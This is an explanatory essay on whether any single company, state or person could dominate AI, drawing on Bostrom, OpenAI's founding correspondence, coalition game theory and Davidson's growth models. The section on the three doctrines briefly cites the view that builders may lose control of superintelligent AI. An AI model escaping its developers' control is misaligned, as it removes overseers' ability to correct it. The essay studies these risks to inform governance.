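# Can any single actor be kept from dominating AI? Coalitions, the spread of resources, and slowing the race

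## What it would mean for one actor to dominate

A small number of companies and the states where they operate now hold the power over artificial intelligence (AI). One of the older questions in AI governance, the study of how societies can steer the technology, is whether that power can stay divided or whether a single company, government or person could overrule everyone else. A related question is whether anyone can slow the competition to build more capable systems.

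Most people who ask these questions have future systems in mind. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or, on a stronger reading, all of humanity combined. Whoever had sole use of such a system could apply it to science, weapons or persuasion at a scale no human workforce could match, and could also use it to develop its own successor. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces this last worry to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Good called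 this an intelligence explosion.

AI resources are whatever gives an actor power through AI: chips and the data centres that house them, trained models, researchers, money, and the factories and armed forces that AI can direct. Compute means the computing capacity developers use to train and run their systems.

### Who counts as an actor

An actor is anything that makes decisions as a unit, such as a person, a company, a state or a bloc of states. Whether anyone dominates can depend on which of these one counts. For example, OpenAI (2024) reports that Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, asked in autumn 2017 for majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. The others refused because they thought this would give one person unilateral control of the technology. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it is one party's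 version, though it reproduces messages from the time. If the others had agreed, one person would have gained control of the company, but a count of companies would not have shown the change.

The same difficulty arises with states. A government can count its companies' data centres as part of its own strength only to the extent that it can direct those companies.

### A lead, a majority and a decisive advantage

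Suppose four actors hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the world's AI resources. The actor with 40 per cent has a lead, meaning it holds more than any other single actor. Some actor always has a lead unless there is an exact tie at the top, so we can infer little about dominance from the fact that a company or country leads in AI.

A majority means holding more than all other actors combined, and no actor here has one. The leader holds 40 and the others hold 60 between them, so if the others stood still, the leader would have to increase its own holdings by more than half to pass them. A merger is quicker. If the two largest actors merged, they would immediately have a majority of 70 against 30 without building any new chips. A merger between the leader and the smallest actor would yield exactly 50, which only ties with the rest. The three smaller actors outweigh the leader as long as they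 act together.

Grouping actors differently can have the same effect as a merger. If the actors with 40 and 20 are companies in one country, and its government can direct both, that state holds 60. If there are only two actors, whoever leads also has the majority. Accounts that reduce the contest to the United States against China therefore make dominance look nearer than a count with more actors would.

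The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can hold a lead or a majority without having one. pimpale proposes a tighter test, which requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than the actor's own, while the actor's own development continues. On this test, a germ that killed nearly everyone except a chosen few might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never release it. Bostrom kept having such an advantage separate from being willing to use it. His version seems better for anyone trying to prevent dominance, because a new government may be willing to use weapons that its predecessor would not.

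No particular share of resources amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. An actor with 60 per cent may lack one if its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to pimpale, an attacker can overcome that deterrent only by breaking at least one of its conditions: that the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, that enough of their weapons survive a first strike, and that the retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. An actor with 10 per cent might conceivably do this with a secret weapon. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a lead must be wide enough and last long enough for the leader to exploit it, and that rivals can usually build a countermeasure faster than the leader can build the means of domination. Wu offers few cases to support the second claim, which would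 fail for any weapon that is slow or impossible to defend against.

A decisive advantage could produce a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A dictator with superintelligent AI would fit the definition, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that every powerful agent followed and enforced. A singleton therefore need not mean rule by a few. Bostrom thought its main attraction was that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. He also saw a danger that if a singleton went bad, its people would have no other state to move to, and no outside power could outcompete it or intervene.

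### Why a share of resources is not power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The percentages in the example measure only what an actor holds, and several things can prevent it from using those holdings to secure the outcomes it favours.

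Two actors' combined resources may be worth less than the same resources held by one. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained that until recently a large cluster of computers had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but had not made any single big experiment faster, so universities could still compete with Google. New techniques for linking hundreds of processors had just changed that. Two companies with 30 and 20 per cent of the world's chips may therefore fall well short of one company with 50, unless they can run the chips together or divide the work well. Knowledge adds up even less, because two companies that know the same method gain nothing by pooling it. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that software and algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less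 for others.

Holdings may also be of little use in a conflict. Critics summarised by pimpale doubt that more capable AI turns quickly into military strength, because new weapons need energy, materials and physical tests, and armies need time to absorb them. Early in the Cold War, the United States had a large nuclear advantage that some of its senior officers wanted to use in a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead. The leader of a state or company has also never commanded everything the organisation owns. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company heads on boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. Loyal AI systems might do the work of these people and so remove the check, which would increase a leader's power even if the organisation's share stayed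 the same.

Share can also greatly understate power, because an actor with a small share may control a bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine tenths of the most advanced chips, by Stead and Hobbs's figure, and could hold up nearly every AI developer without owning a leading model. Whether the bottleneck is hardware or ideas also determines who is likely to come out ahead. Bostrom reasons that computing power is fairly widely distributed and can be bought, so if hardware is the bottleneck, influence over advanced AI will roughly follow existing wealth and power. If progress depends on one missing algorithm, a small group might find it first.

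### The argument for spreading AI, and Bostrom's reply

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep AI out of a single actor's hands. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In the same message, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested that somebody other than Google should then get there first, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Altman thus dismissed slowing AI development before he considered how to spread control of it.

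At its launch in December, OpenAI (2015) declared that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence as ending "as is possible safely". The word "safely" matters because most of the later dispute was about whether broad distribution and safety are compatible.

OpenAI's founders explained their reasoning most clearly in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Levy asked whether free access to AI might also empower a villain. Altman replied that most people are good and that humanity collectively restrains those who are not. He argued that many AI systems would likewise restrain the occasional bad one, but that nothing could counteract a single system vastly more powerful than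 everything else if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. This argument requires, at least, that the many systems be of comparable strength, that their owners be able to control them, and that defenders be able to keep up with attackers.

Alexander disputed the first two. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who discovers how to build advanced AI but wants years of testing before she switches it on. If she has published her work, a careless Dr. Amoral can download it and start at once, so the least cautious person in the world determines when advanced AI is first switched on. Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but he thought neither was likely. He argued that if AI jumped quickly from modest to superhuman ability, there would be hardly any time when many people owned useful systems of similar strength.

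Bostrom's 2017 paper was the fullest reply, and it conceded the founders' central point: if more developers stay close to the front, a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He objected that close competition makes it harder to delay for safety. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer far ahead of its rivals can wait, while one in a tight field gives up its lead to someone less careful. He also did not accept that many AI systems would keep one another in check for people's benefit. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. He also worried about technologies that make attack much easier than defence, such as an engineered microbe, where each additional independent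 owner adds to the chance of release. He tentatively concluded that openness about code and science looks harmful to humanity's chances of survival, but that openness about safety methods looks good.

Openness was also a weak safeguard because a developer can publish while the stakes are low and stop once they are high. Bostrom observed that a policy so easily reversed cannot serve as a credible promise to share. OpenAI's correspondence partly supports his point. In July 2017, nineteen months after the launch, Sutskever's list of what the organisation needed to build safe AGI included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", with exclusive access to a promising chip as one way to get it. This was an internal proposal, written when Google had far more computing power, but it suggests how easily a plan to prevent one actor's supremacy can become a plan to be ahead.

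### Dominance, catastrophe or neither

How much any of this matters depends on what one expects AI to become. Amadori and colleagues sort published opinion into three doctrines.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows, and then to produce weapons that could easily disarm every opponent. Its clearest representative is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it plausible that a lead of mere months would be decisive. Adherents of the extinction doctrine, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect progress about as fast but think the builders will lose control of the AI, so it makes little difference to them who builds it first. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind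 current AI, expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state prevail over all others or wiping out humanity. Some of them still fear mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth.

The labels fit arguments better than people, since one person can appear under several of them. The survey cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that a temporary lead could become durable, for his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and for an essay in the spirit of the replacement doctrine. The survey sorts quotations and does not count how many experts hold each view. Its four writers, who work at the advocacy group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, conclude by calling for international coordination. The survey is still useful for showing that the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and whether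 its owners will be able to control it.

### Two questions that may pull apart

One question is whether power over AI can stay spread widely enough that no actor can overrule the rest. The other is whether the actors can slow a race in which they trade safety for speed because they expect the first to gain most. The same measures may not achieve both. Having more independent developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it also means that more parties have to agree before a pause can hold. Formal models differ on how the number of racers affects their behaviour. Bostrom suggested that a large coalition with a sizeable lead might be better for safety, because it could accept slower or less capable systems for a while without being overtaken, but that is close to the situation that advocates of spreading AI want to avoid.

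The conflict is only partial. Bostrom also thought that developers have less reason to cut corners if they expect a full share of the benefits even when they lose, so a believable promise to share could help with both problems. Enforcement is harder to reconcile with a spread of power. pimpale considers the collective leadership of a joint international AI project to have a decisive strategic advantage if the project is created by an enforceable treaty with strong punishments for countries that defect. An agreement strong enough to slow everyone could therefore create the dominant actor it was meant to prevent, unless its members kept real control over whoever enforced it.

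## Models of coalitions among unequal powers

Game theorists have studied when weaker actors who are together stronger than a leader would combine against it. Two groups of researchers have reached different answers. One wanted to explain the balance of power between states, and the other juntas and similar small ruling groups. Neither group was writing about AI. Both represent each actor's power as a number and assume that any actor or coalition with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest.

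### Buying safety by ceding resources

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that national leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. In their model, leaders work out what position an alliance or war would leave them in before they enter it. They all know what resources each state holds. States can transfer any amount of resources to one another, and a coalition's strength equals the sum of its members' strengths.

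An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. Suppose four actors have 5, 5, 5 and 1 units. Any two of the larger actors hold 10 of the 16 units and win without the smallest. The smallest and one larger actor hold only 6 units and lose, so the smallest is inessential.

Niou and Ordeshook proved that every state survives if and only if every state is essential. A state is essential if some coalition can win only with its help, so it has something to offer when threatened. No coalition needs an inessential state to win, so the other states do better by dividing its resources than by keeping it as an ally.

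A state can survive and still lose most of its resources, so they also asked when no state can take resources from another. They found that this happens only if one state holds exactly half of the total. The others can then match it together but not defeat it. It cannot grow either, because any state that helped it past half would risk being eliminated by it. It also has no reason to help one of the others take resources from another, since it could keep none of them.

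Their example has five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The largest state wins with any single partner. The four smaller states win with 180 between them, but lose if even one of them leaves. All five are therefore essential. Suppose the largest state and one of the states with 50 plan to conquer the other three. They would have to split the total evenly, at 150 each, because a state with more than that could conquer the other. The three threatened states can prevent the war by immediately giving the largest state 30 units. It then has no reason to fight, because it already has the 150 it would have after the war. If the other state with 50 gives all 30 units, the new distribution is 150, 50, 20, 40 and 40, and all five states survive.

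The threatened states here preserve the balance by making the strongest state stronger, which is closer to bandwagoning, or joining the strongest actor, than to balancing in the usual sense of combining against it. The transfer also has to be exact. If the three hand over 31 units instead of 30, the largest state holds 151 against their combined 149 and can eliminate them all. Governments and companies that can only estimate one another's chips, models and talent could not confidently aim for exactly half.

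Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, built a version with nobody to enforce such bargains from outside and asked whether self-interest alone could keep every state sovereign. They concluded that there is at least one world, "albeit an abstract one", in which it does. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, likewise found that both kinds of stability are possible with any number of countries. These results establish that a world of independent powers need not collapse into rule by one, but not how likely such a world is to last.

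### Acting early against a future majority

Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 model holds resources fixed while states bargain. Their *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987) lets states grow at different rates. A state that is harmless today may then be on course to hold a majority of resources, and the others know they will be unable to resist once it does. Niou and Ordeshook found that a coalition may act early against such a state, by war or by other means.

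The five-state example can illustrate both. Suppose everyone expects the state with 120 to double while the others stand still. It will then have 240 against 180 and can eliminate them. The four smaller states can still defeat it today, so they have a reason to attack now. But they could also demand 20 units from it and divide them. The largest state would be left with 100, and after doubling it would have 200 against the others' 200. It would end up with exactly half, and it would probably prefer this to a war that it would lose. (The calculation assumes that the ceded units stop growing in their new owners' hands. If they kept growing, the others would be safer still.)

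A promise to share later would work much less well, because nobody could force the growing state to keep it once that state had a majority. The others therefore need their share while they can still fight.

Early action also requires coalition members to agree on the forecast. Adherents of the dominance doctrine may expect a small lead in AI to become a majority within a few years, while adherents of the replacement doctrine see little reason to support a coalition against the leader. By the time events settle the disagreement, the leader might already be too strong.

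### Coalitions that their own members might break

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study what happens to an alliance after it wins in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). They published the finished model in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each player wants to belong to the ruling coalition and to hold as large a share of its power as possible. Any group with more than half of the power currently in play can expel everyone else. Expulsion is permanent, and nobody inherits the expelled players' power. Players cannot transfer power to one another or make binding promises.

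A coalition in this model is self-enforcing if no subgroup both can and wants to expel the rest. A subgroup can expel the rest if it holds more than half of the coalition's power. It wants to only if it would be self-enforcing afterwards, since otherwise some of its own members would be expelled in turn. The definition is therefore applied to the smallest groups first. A single player is always self-enforcing, but two players of unequal power never are, because the stronger expels the weaker. Three can be, as long as none has more power than the other two combined. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that three-person juntas should therefore be more common than two-person ones.

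Suppose three players have 3, 4 and 5 units. The players with 4 and 5 could expel the player with 3, and both of their shares would rise. But the player with 4 would then be alone with a stronger partner and would be expelled next, so it refuses. The same reasoning deters every other pair, so the three stay together even if they don't trust one another.

If a fourth player with power 10 joins the players with powers 3, 4 and 5, the three smaller players expel it. They hold 12 of the 22 units of power, and we have just seen that they can stay together. The strongest player cannot prevent this by recruiting one or two of them, because it outweighs any two of them combined and could expel them once they had helped it win. Here only one self-enforcing coalition could win. If there were several, the one with the least total power would rule, because its members get larger shares.

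With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three smaller players hold even more, 13 out of 23. But the players with 2 and 4 have a combined power of 6, so they know the player with 7 would expel them after a joint victory. The players with 4 and 7 are safe in a coalition with the strongest, because their combined 11 exceeds its 10. These three rule and expel the player with 2.

The strongest player has 10 units in both cases, but it is eliminated in one and safe in the other because the remaining power is spread more evenly in one case than in the other. A leader is in most danger when its rivals are close to one another in strength, because none of them has to fear being dominated by an ally. The leader would be safer if one rival were much stronger than the rest.

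Adding a fifth player can protect everyone from expulsion. If the players have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the four smaller players hold 22 of the total 42, enough to expel the largest. But the player with 10 will not join them, because the players with 3, 4 and 5 would turn on it once the largest was gone. The largest cannot form a smaller ruling group either, because it would outweigh its partners combined in any coalition that left somebody out, so all five survive.

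But this peace depends on all four smaller players staying. If any one of them leaves, even the one with 3, the other three hold at most 19 against 20, and the largest player takes everything. Similarly, a small AI developer that sells itself to the leader, goes bankrupt or gives up frontier work for safety reasons may remove the small amount of opposing power that kept the leader below a majority, so one developer's restraint can help another to dominate.

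A leader just short of a majority is also in an unstable position. Against rivals with 3, 4 and 5 units, a player with 11 is still eliminated, but a player with 13 rules alone. Such a leader has a strong reason to grow quickly or hide its growth, and its rivals have a strong reason to act first. If the model is even roughly right, a leader's fear of being eliminated can drive a race as much as its hope of winning.

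All of this depends on players looking several moves ahead. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed that a junta of short-sighted players can end in one-person rule even if no member planned it from the start. In the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, a short-sighted player with 4 sees only that expelling the weakest member raises its own share from a third to four ninths. It agrees, and the player with 5 then expels it.

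### Why the two models disagree

| Powers | Threatened actors can cede resources | No ceding, and allies can expel one another |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | All four survive | The actor with 10 is eliminated |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | All four survive | The actor with 2 is eliminated |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five survive | All five survive |

Every actor in the table is essential, so the balance-of-power model predicts that everyone survives. Take powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 again, and suppose that the three smaller actors join forces against the strongest. In the balance-of-power model, the strongest actor can give 6 units to the actor with 5, leaving itself with 4. The recipient then stops fighting because it holds 11 of the 22 units, the most it could hope to get from a war, and the former leader survives. In the ruling-coalition model, the leader can only promise to spare the actor with 5 later.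 That promise is worthless because the leader would still be twice as strong as its partner.

The power to cede resources therefore replaces trust, because once the units have been transferred, the recipient is stronger whatever the giver later decides. Without that option, each player needs allies that will still need it after the victory, and only certain coalitions meet that condition.

Some AI resources can be ceded in this way and others cannot. A company can hand over chips or money. It can also offer online access to its models, but it can later withdraw that access, so the offer is closer to a promise. Copying a model strengthens the recipient without weakening the giver. An actor that copied everything its rival knew would only match that rival, so it could not reach half of the total as long as anyone else held anything. Copying may help spread power, but it cannot produce the exact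 transfer that provides safety in the balance-of-power model. That model seems to fit a world where power comes mainly from hardware, and the ruling-coalition model one where actors depend on secret knowledge and revocable access.

### Helping an ally against a common rival

A third line of research allows transfers between allies who never threaten each other. It uses Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited budgets across several contests and the side that spends more on a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys a version in which two players each fight the same opponent over separate sets of contests. Each player cares only about its own contests, but one can still gain by giving part of its budget to the other, because the opponent then shifts some of its own budget from the donor's contests to the recipient's.

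In an example from *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024), a stronger ally gives part of its budget to a weaker one, and both do better against their common opponent. The opponent has a budget of 1. The weaker ally has 0.5 and fights over contests worth 1, while the stronger has 1.5 and fights over contests worth 1.2. The formulas require each side to keep to its budget only on average, not in every round, which makes the game much easier to solve. Without a transfer, the opponent sends about 0.79 of its budget against the weaker ally, and the weaker and stronger allies expect to win 0.32 and 1.12. If the stronger ally gives away 0.2, the opponent sends 0.87 against the weaker one, and the allies expect to win 0.40 and 1.14.

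Some of what real allies send each other is usually lost on the way. In this example, if only half of the gift arrives, no transfer helps both players, and a donor who gives 0.2 ends up slightly worse off. Both can gain only if the recipient gets at least about 51 per cent of what the donor sends. Shah and colleagues find, however, that this threshold depends on the budgets and the stakes. As long as part of the gift arrives, both players can gain in some games.

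*Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, 2023) lets allies trade contests as well as budgets, and finds that some combined trade helps both allies in almost every case. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (2024) uses a different rule for deciding who wins and also identifies conditions under which such "enemy-of-my-enemy" alliances are beneficial. According to Paarporn and Marden, a player without a willing ally never gains by publicly throwing away part of its budget, but it can gain by surrendering some of its contests, because the opponent may then turn its attention to another player. This is probably bad for the new target.

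These games give smaller AI developers a reason other than goodwill to support one another. Two companies that compete with the same giant in different markets might both gain if one lent the other computing capacity. But the games leave out the ruling-coalition model's central worry, that a strengthened ally may later become the threat. The case for helping is therefore stronger when the allies want different things than when they are all trying to build the same AGI.

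### How well the assumptions fit AI

In both coalition models, a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power, but AI resources held by separate companies often add up to less. Among actors with 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three smaller ones together outweigh the largest only if they lose less than a sixth of their combined strength in joining forces. With 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the four smaller actors must lose less than one eleventh. A coalition can also be stronger than the sum of its members. An actor that supplies something everyone needs, such as advanced chips, may contribute far more by withholding it from the leader than its share of power would suggest.

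Players in the models know one another's exact strength. AI developers do not, because a company can keep an algorithm or an unreleased AI system secret. Three actors with 3, 4 and 5 units who believe that the leader has 10 will expect to win together, but if it has 13 they will lose. If they cannot tell which is true, they may not try, even when they would have won. They may also attack a leader that was never close to a majority. Secrecy makes both mistakes more likely, and the models cannot be used to predict which would be more common.

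The ruling-coalition calculations also assume that strength stays roughly constant while a coalition forms. A leader with 10 units needs to grow by just over a fifth to outweigh rivals whose combined strength stays at 12. The rivals have time to negotiate if that takes ten years, but if AI systems speed up AI research enough for it to take six months, the rivals may have to act before they agree on whether there is a threat. The models are therefore most reassuring if progress is gradual, and much less reassuring under the dominance doctrine's assumptions.

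These models also treat each player as a single decision-maker. But a state may be unable to direct its companies, and a company's researchers may resign or join a competitor. Such divisions could break up a coalition that looks stable in the model or weaken a leader that looks unbeatable. The ruling-coalition model can at least be applied inside an organisation, since its players can be directors, generals or founders rather than states. It can then be used to examine whether any of them could expel the others, which would be easier if AI replaced the staff on whom the others depend.

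The assumption that a bare majority can eliminate everyone else is probably the least realistic. It may be impossible to eliminate an actor with nuclear weapons, however large the majority against it, and eliminating other actors may take an advantage of much more than one unit. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's 2008 model allows for a higher threshold. If a group needs more than 60 per cent of the power, the actors with 3, 4 and 5 units can no longer expel the one with 10, since they hold only about 55 per cent. The ruling coalition becomes 3, 4 and 10, and the actor with 5 is eliminated. A modest change in how hard it is to defeat an opponent keeps the strongest actor in the coalition and eliminates the second strongest. Predictions about named companies or countries would need far better measurements than anyone has.

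Neither model has a government above the players, an assumption that fits states reasonably well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders. The assumption fits companies within one country badly, because a court or regulator can enforce a contract between them or block a merger. A smaller company can then rely on promises that would be worthless between rival states, as long as the government remains stronger than the companies it regulates.

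### When the winning coalition dominates

Preventing the strongest actor from dominating does not necessarily keep power spread out. When the actors with power 3, 4 and 5 eliminate the one with power 10, they hold all the remaining power. If they then make decisions as a single bloc, they become one actor with complete control and may form a singleton by Bostrom's definition. People outside the coalition might be no safer than they were under the old leader.

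The members still restrain one another. The largest has 5 of the 12 units, so it cannot overrule the other two combined, and each member has a reason to protect the weakest. This lasts only while their strengths stay close. If the largest grew by a little more than 40 per cent while its partners did not grow, it would outweigh both of them combined and could expel them.

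## Models of growth: whether a lead turns into a majority

The coalition models take each actor's strength or growth rate as given. But that rate may depend on the actor's size. If larger actors grow faster, a leader could come to outweigh everyone else combined without a merger or a war.

### When size feeds growth

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, expanding by about the same percentage each year. If two economies of 60 and 40 units both double, they reach 120 and 80, and the larger still has 60 per cent of the total. As long as everyone grows at the same exponential rate, shares stay constant, so a leader with less than half the total never gains a majority.

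Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A country can already use its output to build more factories, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the output of those new workers could be used to build still more. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

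He illustrates the effect on shares with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output and t is the time in years. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a country twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose two countries start with 51 and 49 units of output, and neither trade with each other nor copy each other's technology. If k is 0.001, they initially grow at 5.1 and 4.9 per cent a year.

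| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| 10 | 104 | 96 | 52% |
| 15 | 217 | 185 | 54% |
| 18 | 622 | 415 | 60% |
| 19 | 1,645 | 710 | 70% |
| 19.5 | 9,273 | 1,101 | 89% |

The shares hardly change for fifteen years, and then the larger country's share rises from 54 to 89 per cent in less than five. A rival that waited for clear evidence of a growing gap would have little time left to respond.

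The equation gives the larger country infinite output after about 19.6 years, so growth must slow before then, and the final shares depend on when it does. The smaller country follows the same path about ten months later. If growth levelled off once both were doubling their output every year, the larger country would end up with about 1.7 times the output of the smaller, or 64 per cent of the total. By the time the larger country has 89 per cent, it is doubling its output about every 20 days. Davidson thinks that labour and infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, but a leader with a longer head start would not need to grow that fast. In his example, a country starts with 1.5 times its rival's output, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's output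 128 times larger.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade freely grow together, so a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that if it tried to outgrow everyone on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it instead. With the same equation and the same k, the United States' share of the total would fall to about 1 per cent after 13 years. This depends on the other countries staying open to one another. If they were five closed economies with 15 units each, a leader with 25 would outgrow them all and have 85 per cent of the total after 39 years.

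A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow a united rest of the world. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If the United States made a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else, it would produce over 70 per cent of world output; China would produce two thirds if it did the same. The comparison is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a tiny share. A bloc might not need to increase its share, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

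No country can currently make everything that growth requires. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent, and if its output soon doubled every year or faster, it would quickly return to its earlier level. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its majority.

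The assumption that everyone loses equally matters a great deal. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' fell to half, its 60 units and their 40 would both become 20. A leader that depends on foreign chips might well lose more than its rivals.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, publication or theft. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. Customers can also train their own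 systems on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

Davidson expects the leading country's own companies to account for much of AI's spread to other countries. AI systems that can think but can't do physical work are most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. German factories would make the new robots, which could then build the next generation there.

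To prevent this, a government would have to forbid sales that make its country richer in the short run. Each sale benefits the seller, but the whole country loses relative power. Davidson doubts that the United States would make the effort by default, partly because many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies. He thinks such an effort would be more likely if a small group had seized power in the leading country, or if a bloc of American allies extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. China could lead a similar bloc.

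He tentatively concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, held together internally and made a concerted effort to block diffusion. Partial secrecy might not be enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. In this model, secrecy can slow them considerably, but they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That may be too late if the leader has already used its advantage.

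### Whether a winning bloc would split again

A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form such a bloc in the first place.

The same worry holds coalitions together in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, and their reasoning suggests that it offers only partial protection. With 100 people of almost equal power, a group of 51 would not form, because 31 of its members could afterwards expel the other 20 and stay together. A group of 63 could form safely, because any majority of the 63 would itself be liable to split, but the 37 people left out would still lose everything.

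Davidson gives further reasons why the precedent might not deter anyone. Members might gamble on ending up in the final group, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite a bloc against outsiders without giving its members a reason to turn on each other. And if a single country outgrows the rest of the world, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

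### Space, and a single company

Growth on Earth may eventually reach a technological limit, after which followers can catch up. Davidson treats resources in space as a separate route to dominance because they could make a temporary lead permanent. Space offers far more energy than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of what the sun emits. A country that temporarily had 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials, and would keep that share even after its rivals had matched its technology. Claiming resources in proportion to output would only preserve existing shares, however. A country with 60 per cent could reach 99 per cent only if the first to arrive could exclude the others, which Davidson considers plausible but leaves open.

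He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its research and then buying up most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings) than everyone else combined. The world's physical capital is worth roughly 400 trillion dollars. If the company started with 1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month to reach 512 trillion.

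Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, which would give the company less than 2 trillion dollars' worth after nine months. He later added that the better starting point is the more capable AI that would exist after an intelligence explosion, and that this makes the scenario more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely. A company does have one advantage over a country, in that it can more easily refuse every sale that would help others catch up.

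### If nobody is left to leak secrets

Diffusion might largely stop once AI systems do the research. Knowledge now leaves companies mainly through people, who change jobs, publish, talk to friends or spy for someone else. If AI systems did all the work inside a guarded data centre, very few people would know anything worth leaking. Followers might also be too slow at copying products. A team that needs six months to take apart and copy a rival's product is a serious competitor today, but if the rival made ten years' worth of progress in those six months, the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it.

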